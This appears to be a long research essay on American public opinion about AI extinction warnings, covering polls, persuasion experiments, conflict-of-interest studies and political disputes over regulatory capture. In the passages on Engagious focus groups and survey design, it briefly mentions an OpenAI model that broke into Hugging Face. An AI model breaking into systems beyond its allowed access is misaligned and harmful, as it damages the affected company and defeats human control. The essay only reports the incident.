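Rethink Priorities got similar results in June 2023, just after the extinction statement came out, when it asked people who disagreed with the statement why they did. A little over a third said other problems were more important, and a little under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Newspaper commentators were already accusing the signatories of seeking publicity, but respondents more often gave reasons to do with the risk itself.

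A company's actions can affect its reputation more than its warnings do. When Slingshot asked about the six companies, a 62-year-old woman in Ohio volunteered that Anthropic's refusal "to bow down to the demands of the White House" had made her prefer it to the others. In a later question, Slingshot told respondents that Anthropic would not let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted it. People in both parties praised the company. The question made Anthropic look good and left out the government's reasons, which partly explains the praise. But the woman in Ohio spoke before hearing this description. She believed in the company's principles because they had got it into trouble, reasoning that resembles the economists' test of a costly signal.

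### Companies compared with the government

In the United States, distrust of AI companies does not go with trust in those who regulate them. The table gives the share of adults who expressed at least some trust or confidence in the companies and in their regulators.

| Who, and to do what | Poll | At least some trust |
|---|---|---|
| American companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 33% |
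| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | Gallup, 2026 | 27% |
| The American government, to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 25% |
| Leaders of AI companies, for no stated purpose | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 24% |

The two Pew figures are the fairest comparison because they come from the same survey of 5,119 people. Americans had less confidence in the government than in the companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government had risen from 62 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent. Democrats used to be more confident than Republicans but had become less so. The most likely reason is the change of president between the 2024 survey and this one, so the government figure partly measures what people think of Trump.

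People can have little confidence in the government and still want it to do more to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68 per cent of adults, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 per cent said it had done too much. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October with a similar result. Pew asked whether the government would regulate "effectively", and people could say no because they feared either weak rules or clumsy ones. A science teacher in Utah, interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, complained of weak regulation, saying she thought the government's policy was to "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

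Trust in businesses' use of AI was lower still when the AI boom began. It rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025), and then fell to 27 per cent. The rise came after the extinction statement, so executives' warnings did not steadily destroy this trust.

Many Americans also accept industry funding for AI research. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that generative AI is designed to operate in the public's best interest, yet 52 per cent supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 47 per cent for federal funding. Support for industry funding was 65 per cent among those with the most faith in science as an institution and 68 per cent among people with incomes of $200,000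 or more. Some respondents may have preferred that taxpayers not pay. The question also covered all AI research, so the results don't show whether people would accept a company paying for a study of its own product's dangers.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

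### Who should make the rules

The 86 per cent support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll is among the most lopsided results in any poll on AI. The word "independent" accounts for much of that support, because it excludes the companies without requiring anyone to choose the government, and most people distrust both.

Polls that list who might oversee AI produce less agreement. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey that let people choose more than one option. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent wanted each company to do it. When asked who should write the rules, 54 per cent of the same people chose the government, 53 per cent wanted companies to work together on a shared set and only 16 per cent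 would let each company make its own.

The 53 per cent should alarm anyone who accepts the capture explanation, because Stigler would have expected the largest companies to seek just such an agreement on the rules for their industry. The public's distrust offers limited protection against regulatory capture, because although people object to a company supervising itself, many don't object to the companies jointly setting the rules for everyone.

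When people could choose only one supervisor for AI, no option came close to a majority. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, found that 23 per cent chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, the most popular option. An industry coalition got 18 per cent, or 29 per cent among people who use AI every day, and a fifth of respondents were not sure. A federal regulator had looked more popular in July 2023, when Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported 56 per cent in favour and 14 per cent against, but that question offered no alternative. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 per cent preferred the states and a third had no view.

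Support for rules on AI does not prove that people believe the warnings about extinction, and a politician who wants safety tests does not need to convince voters of that risk. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies, including compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83 per cent of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact.

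People are less clear about whom to blame when AI does harm. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65 per cent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Ahmadzai thinks companies can exploit this attitude by describing a failure as the act of a machine that "went rogue". However, some respondents may have meant that the manufacturer should pay.

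### What the correlations leave open

Suppose Politico and Quinnipiac had asked the same people both questions, and those who distrusted the leaders were twice as likely to call the warnings marketing. Distrust could have made people dismiss the warnings, or people could have dismissed the warnings first and then lost trust in the executives for repeating them. A third factor, such as a lifelong suspicion of big business, could also explain both attitudes.

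These possibilities are hard to separate in Vigers and Lall's results. Among people who want to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 30 per cent trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56 per cent of those who want to develop it as fast as possible. Distrust may well create demand for rules. But people who use AI also trust it more than average, so some of the difference could come from familiarity with AI, which might make people both trust it more and want it developed faster.

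Interviewing the same people more than once, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did with 1,241 people in the spring and summer of 2026, could show whether people lose trust in the companies before or after they change their minds about the danger. But the order wouldn't prove that one change caused the other, because a news story such as the break-in at Hugging Face might affect both attitudes, one faster than the other. To find out whether suspicion of the companies' motives changes what people believe, researchers have to raise that suspicion in some randomly chosen people and not in others.

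## What experiments show about messages and messengers

Reading about the risk of extinction from AI makes people think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it does not noticeably reduce their concern about the harms AI already causes. Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich found this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the most direct test so far of the distraction explanation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

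In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

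The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some results will look significant by chance. An asterisk marks the changes that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for this.

| Rating (and scale) | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
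| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people, the rating rose slightly. Judging by its p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if extinction stories make present harms seem less serious, the effect is small.

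The extinction headlines increased concern about immediate harms in February, but the June increase was smaller and not statistically significant after the correction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore overstates the evidence when it argues that the headlines clearly increased this concern. A commenter on the post added that the result does not show whether talk of present harms might reduce concern about extinction.

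The ratings are rather crude. Respondents thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about the same, so they can hardly have been judging impact by lives lost. They also rated each kind of risk separately and could give high marks to everything, which makes the ratings a poor test of whether one risk draws limited attention away from another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes and invited them to sign a petition, but their published test of the distraction explanation relies on the ratings. Reading five headlines once in a survey is also far less exposure than three years of news.

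### Legislators and funders

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, responded to the experiments by admitting he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In remarks that the LessWrong post quotes, he distinguished distraction in individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction in the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy. He doubts that the second kind has happened either. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

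Narayanan's view is informed, but it is not experimental evidence. Legislators have limited time for hearings, whereas survey respondents can worry more about everything at once. A foundation with a fixed budget faces an even stricter limit, because a dollar it spends on preventing extinction cannot also pay for research on biased software. Talk of extinction could still help both causes if it brought in new donors or persuaded legislators to spend more time on AI, but opinion surveys cannot establish whether it does.

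Researchers could test legislators directly, as Schiff and Schiff did in a similar experiment (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some expert information and some only a description of the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and attendance at a webinar. Compared with the description alone, stories raised engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (LSE, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Another was about competition with China. Legislators responded equally well to ethical and economic arguments.

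None of the emails mentioned extinction. A follow-up could send an extinction story to half the offices, chosen at random, and invite all of them to a webinar on wrongful arrests a month later. Lower attendance from the offices that were sent the story would be evidence that extinction stories distract from issues like wrongful arrests in the places where distraction would do the most damage. Clicks are a weak sign of interest, though, and may well come from interns.

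### Changing minds and moving people to act

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously have concluded that they should talk to the public about other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

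Jobs ranked first among the themes, closely followed by children, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover.

This method forces people to choose, which helps a campaigner who can print only one leaflet, but it only ranks the messages. It can't show whether all 18 messages moved people or none did, and participants didn't have to sign anything. Three sentences are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction, and with so few, a single message can skew a theme's average. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral.

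The ranking is still hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction explanation. A company hoping to draw public attention away from jobs and children would have chosen the theme least able to compete with them. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and other groups that want stronger rules on AI, propose almost the opposite, which is to use concern about jobs and children to build support for measures that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

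Other studies have measured belief, which a message can change without making people act. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition, in which 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

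Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data would be if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to extinction.

The evidence on safety testing is weaker than a factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues asked everyone the same set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set afterwards, so if the second set invited gloomier answers, that could look like a change of mind. They also compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with their earlier ones. Comparing them with the answers of people who had read neutral articles would have been a better check.

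The experiment was mainly about those 718 other readers, some of whom read about AI in human terms, as something that thinks and makes decisions, while others read much the same text in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, including how they divided the blame for an accident among the user, the developer and the AI. This is some evidence against Ahmadzai's fear that describing AI in human terms helps companies to escape blame. But one of the accidents was a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and people may reason differently about a cyberattack.

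An audience at Harvard heard a longer argument on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. A third raised their estimate, 7 per cent lowered it and the rest stayed in the same range.

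Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic room for an hour and then answering the same question again. The audience was also far from typical, since 93 per cent already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before the talk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high. Soares also gave the talk, co-authored the survey and had a book to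 promote. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the possible pressure on respondents to give the answer the speaker wanted.

An earlier study, Georgiadis (2023), *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, had a similar design and similar weaknesses. Ten groups of 50 people each read an article or watched a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. One video featured Musk and another was a CNN item about Hawking, but the two differed in content as well as speaker, so a difference in their effects could have come from either.

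### The Engagious dial tests

Company leaders appeared as messengers in focus groups that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. The groups used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

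Engagious wanted a script that would persuade all four groups to support safety rules. The script began with familiar complaints about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, which Engagious expected to earn listeners' trust before it turned to catastrophe. In July, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this "fairly convincing", but conservatives did not.

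For August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people no longer saw warnings of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

After hearing the August script, conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men objected that China could still do as it liked, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which made promises about health, food and economic growth,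 but participants did not believe many of those promises.

These results fit the idea that people discount a warning from someone who sells the product, but don't have to take anyone's word for an actual break-in. They also fit polls in which concern about extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives. But two rounds of focus groups cannot establish that the executives were the problem in July.

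Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, so the August script might have worked just as well with the three names left in. The firm also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants received much better, and added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and the rounds were weeks apart, so differences between the participants or in the news could have affected the results. People in a focus group also hear one another, and one forceful talker can influence the rest. The firm gives neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large a "sizable" effect was.

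To separate the effect of the executives from that of the incident, a study would need four scripts, assigned at random by computer, with the executives alone, the incident alone, both, and neither. The study should also test the three men separately, because a conservative who ignores Altman might listen to Musk.

Even if the incident persuaded people, it may have done so because it was vivid and not because it was real. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All of them increased concern, but the stories with a victim increased it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the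 only one set in the future and entirely made up.

### Scientists, journalists and unsigned quotations

One in five Americans polled say they trust nobody for guidance on AI safety, while others name university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If people acted on these preferences, a message's persuasiveness should depend on who delivers it.

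One randomised experiment on AI has varied the messenger, and it found that the messenger made almost no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, reports the experiment. The 2,142 American participants received either a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The text was either positive, about AI saving energy, or negative, about AI consuming it, and it came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group, which received no text, averaged 8.5.

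| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message changed people's views a lot, while its source made a difference of two points at most. Of the many other outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only one, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and that could easily be chance. The negative text also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. A warning about one harm can evidently raise concern about others, as one would expect if worries about AI tend to reinforce each other.

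Messengers may still matter for warnings of extinction. The news outlet in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both messengers relied on the same authority, and neither was selling AI. The subject was also energy use, which people can imagine someone measuring, and readers have more reason to consider the source when nobody can check the claim.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, took the opposite approach. Their survey of almost 6,200 Americans included quotations from well-known people without naming them. Sixty per cent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, 38 per cent agreed with Altman that AI would speed up scientific progress and improve lives, and 32 per cent agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Andreessen's words were unpopular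 even though respondents were not told that an investor had written them. Toscano and Stone could have measured how much each name raises or lowers agreement by showing the names to half of their respondents.

Field's attempt to persuade AI experts also varied the message and the messenger together. He randomly assigned the experts in his survey to read one of four passages. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a computer scientist; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. The three warnings make different arguments, and Joy's is mostly about other technologies, so the design cannot isolate the effect of the writer's reputation. With only 111 respondents across the four passages, it also could not have detected a modest effect.

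### Telling readers who paid

There is much more experimental evidence on how people react when they learn that a researcher has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias the researcher's judgement. Most of it is about medicine, food or economics, but it is relevant to AI because frontier companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI's dangers.

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read the main finding of a study and rated how much they believed it. They then learned of a randomly chosen conflict of interest and reported how it affected their belief. On average, trust fell by 28 per cent. It fell further among the public than among economists, but even the most eminent economists trusted the findings substantially less.

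The size of the payment mattered little. Trust fell by 37 per cent when the researcher had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44 per cent when the fee was $1 million. Control over the work mattered more. When a company supplied private data, trust fell by 52 per cent if it kept the right to review the paper but rose by 12 per cent if it gave up that right. A scientist who takes a small grant from OpenAI may therefore lose nearly as much credibility as one who takes a large grant, and might recover some of it by showing that the company cannot interfere.

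These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary reading. Barrios and colleagues told respondents at the start that the study was about conflicts of interest, then asked them directly how each conflict changed their view. Few people would answer that a million dollars made no difference. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), a randomised trial with French general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosures in the summaries of drug trials had a large effect on the doctors' confidence. Yet in an American survey that Barrios and colleagues cite, doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry, rather than the government, had funded the trial. A busy reader may overlook a line about funding but is unlikely to miss that Sam Altman runs OpenAI when his name is in the headline, so people may react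 more to an executive's conflict of interest than to a funding disclosure.

Company involvement can also lower trust before research has produced any results. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, asked people about planned research on the health effects of trans fats or genetically modified food. In the first of three experiments, with 526 people, the partners were a random combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and a campaigning group of scientists. People thought the research would be less fair if a company took part, and so were less willing to accept it as a legitimate source of knowledge. Kimin Eom, quoted in ANU's *Big funding big doubts*, says that information about scientists' financial motives also lowers trust in science generally.

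In most of this research, readers could easily guess which result the sponsor wanted, such as a food company wanting its food to be found safe. It is harder to tell whether an AI company gains or loses by warning of extinction. The hype explanation implies that it gains, while the tobacco comparison implies that it loses. The funding experiments therefore give good reason to expect people to discount an AI company's reassurances, but much less reason to expect them to discount its warnings.

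### The experiment nobody has run

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to receive the same extinction warning from either an AI company or an independent scientist. Researchers could easily run one by writing a short warning that either speaker might plausibly give, then attributing it to the chief executive of a frontier AI company, attributing it to a professor who takes no money from such companies, or leaving it unsigned. Comparing both signed versions with the unsigned one would show whether the executive's name weakens the message or the professor's name strengthens it.

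The trial should also include a reassurance of the same length, from the same speakers, that AI poses no serious risk of extinction. Without it, a weak response to the executive's warning might just reflect distrust of anything executives say. People who accept the hype explanation would probably discount the warning more, while those who see AI companies as another tobacco industry would probably discount the reassurance more.

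Using famous speakers would complicate the comparison, because Hinton and Altman differ in much more than their employers. Most participants should therefore read about invented speakers with realistic jobs, and learn afterwards that the speakers were invented. A smaller group could read statements from real people. The speakers could usefully include a company safety researcher and a former employee who gave up shares in order to speak, since economists would expect the former employee to be more convincing. Given what Engagious found, the researchers should recruit enough liberals and conservatives to analyse each group separately.

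Half of the participants in each group could first read a sentence saying that critics call such warnings marketing, to test whether suspicion itself changes beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison similarly told people that ChatGPT was biased. All participants would then estimate the chance of extinction, say whether the speaker was sincere, rank AI against other political issues and decide whether to send a message to their representative. A second survey a month later would test whether any effects lasted.

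The trial would have to be large to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter across a whole electorate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to compare two speakers. To test whether the executive's disadvantage differs by that amount between warnings and reassurances, they would need about 3,100 in each of four groups, or some 12,500 in all, which is not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. If the executive persuaded people as well as the professor did, distrust of the companies could not be what stops the public from acting on their warnings, however common that distrust is in polls.

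## How politicians have used the charge of self-interest

American politicians and their advisers have argued both for and against regulation by accusing AI companies of warning about danger for their own gain. At a Senate hearing in 2023, the witness who made this accusation wanted independent scientists to check the companies' work. By 2025, members of the Trump administration were using it to argue that the government should leave AI alone.

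### Altman's request for a licence

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require a licence and safety tests for AI models above a certain level of capability. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) reported that he wanted a new agency to issue the licences, and remarked that the leaders of a new technology had perhaps never before come so close to begging for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported the idea of an agency, but Congress never created one.

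Some journalists were immediately suspicious. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described the plea as "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation anyway may as well welcome it and help shape it. This is milder than the capture explanation, since it assumes Altman was making the best of something he could not prevent.

*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record, contains better evidence of self-interest. Altman said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so the company was already doing much of what he proposed to make compulsory. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules on risky uses of AI to rules on the technology itself. She also urged companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics and to set up an ethics board, both of which IBM had already done. Each standard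 would have required little change from its proposer but might have required much more from a rival. But a careful company would also recommend its own precautions, so this doesn't prove that either witness sought an advantage.

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had founded AI companies, said that the large companies' plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and that the sums at stake were "mindboggling". He pointed out that OpenAI had begun by promising to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He concluded that independent scientists should be able to examine AI systems before their release.

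Extinction came up only because the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered optimistically about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was. When pressed again, Altman said he feared that "we cause significant harm to the world", but he did not repeat his earlier remark.

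### The Paris summit

J.D. Vance, the American vice president, used the charge of self-interest to argue against regulation at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In remarks reproduced in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

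Vance's question is in line with Stigler's argument, but he treated it as though it had only one answer. A safety rule can benefit both the public and a large company, as Peltzman's example of drug testing shows. Vance also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology firms (Newsday, 2025). The firms he wanted to protect from European rules included some of the incumbents he suspected of wanting rules at home. Both complaints can be fair if they concern different rules, but they show why anyone alleging capture needs to say which rule would help which company.

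Most of Vance's speech was about growth. Nover (2025) quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Incumbents' motives were a supporting argument, and he could have reached the same conclusion without it.

Other governments were moving in the same direction for their own reasons. Britain had hosted the first of these summits, on AI safety, in 2023. PBS News reported that in Paris more than 60 countries, including China, signed a document on responsible AI, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesman said that the text did not deal adequately with national security and that the decision was "not about the U.S." He did not accuse any company of exaggerating. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

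The European Union was already putting its AI Act into force, and Vance criticised the law mainly for burdening companies. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed his speech and blamed "anti-innovation interest groups" for trying to slow AI at the earlier summits. The complaint had little to do with regulatory capture, because it was aimed at campaigners rather than companies.

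### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The accusation became a public quarrel between the White House and Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had given a speech about his fear of AI and published it in his newsletter on 13 October. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) wrote that AI systems had begun to show signs of awareness of their own situation. He was scared because something complicated was going on inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict, and he didn't think it mattered whether they were really conscious. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his statement that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

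David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks claimed that Anthropic caused the wave of state laws and that it did so to hurt smaller rivals. Anyone can check the first claim against Anthropic's lobbying, but the motive is much harder to establish. Clark's essay is weak evidence for either claim. According to the technology site 404 Media, Clark called for suitable policies, but his specific advice was that AI companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's worries. Openness is not much of a barrier to start-ups, and Sacks's post did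 not name a rule that would be one.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply did not address the charge, since a company can agree with the White House about most things and still want a rule that hampers its competitors. Market Briefs' *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025) reported that Amodei published his own defence of the company about a week later.

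In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) took Sacks to mean that the whole conversation about AI safety was one company's commercial tactic, and noted that this claim was convenient for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. People worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, which counts against this version of the charge. As a venture capitalist, Sacks also had a professional reason to sympathise with start-ups.

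In March 2026, Sacks made a different complaint, saying on the *All-In* podcast that the heads of AI companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* lists remarks of this sort, including Amodei's prediction that AI could wipe out large numbers of white-collar jobs. The previous October, Sacks had described the fear as a clever strategy, but now he was worried about its effect on public opinion. Several chief executives shared that worry, telling Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. The two complaints are compatible if the warnings impress investors and repel everyone else, as Axios suggested. But a company whose real aim was favourable regulation would be taking a large risk by encouraging people who might prefer to shut it down.

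### An admission or a ploy

When Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, politicians took the same warnings in opposite ways.

| Speaker | What the warnings are | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | An admission by the people who build AI | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Ro Khanna, Democratic congressman | Evidence that nobody is in control | A federal agency that certifies models before release |
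| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | An account of "dangerous and frightening" risks | Some guardrails |
| David Sacks | A bid for capture, and fear of lawsuits | Companies can slow down by themselves |
| Donald Trump | "A hoax" | No slowdown |

Sanders supported the warning by pointing to who was giving it. In a post that Common Dreams quotes, he wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. By using the word "admit", he assumes that the warning hurts the companies, as a cigarette maker's confession would. Someone who accepts the hype explanation would say that the people building the technology were boasting.

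Sanders and his allies are as critical of the companies' motives as Sacks is. Khanna told Congress to put safety "before the profits of tech lords". William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not slow down as long as they had to compete for market share. On this view, the companies' warning is true and greed explains why they keep building something they fear, whereas Sacks thinks greed explains the warning. Pointing out that AI companies want money therefore does not settle the disagreement.

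Other Democrats said little about motive. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were compulsory safeguards and a thorough testing regime, Common Dreams reported. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch.

On 13 September, at a golf tournament in Ireland, Trump said that the warnings were exaggerated, MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" but accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He also phoned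 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the danger was a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. Huang has called the risks overblown. A slowdown in AI would presumably also slow Nvidia's chip sales, but Trump did not suggest that this affected Huang's judgement.

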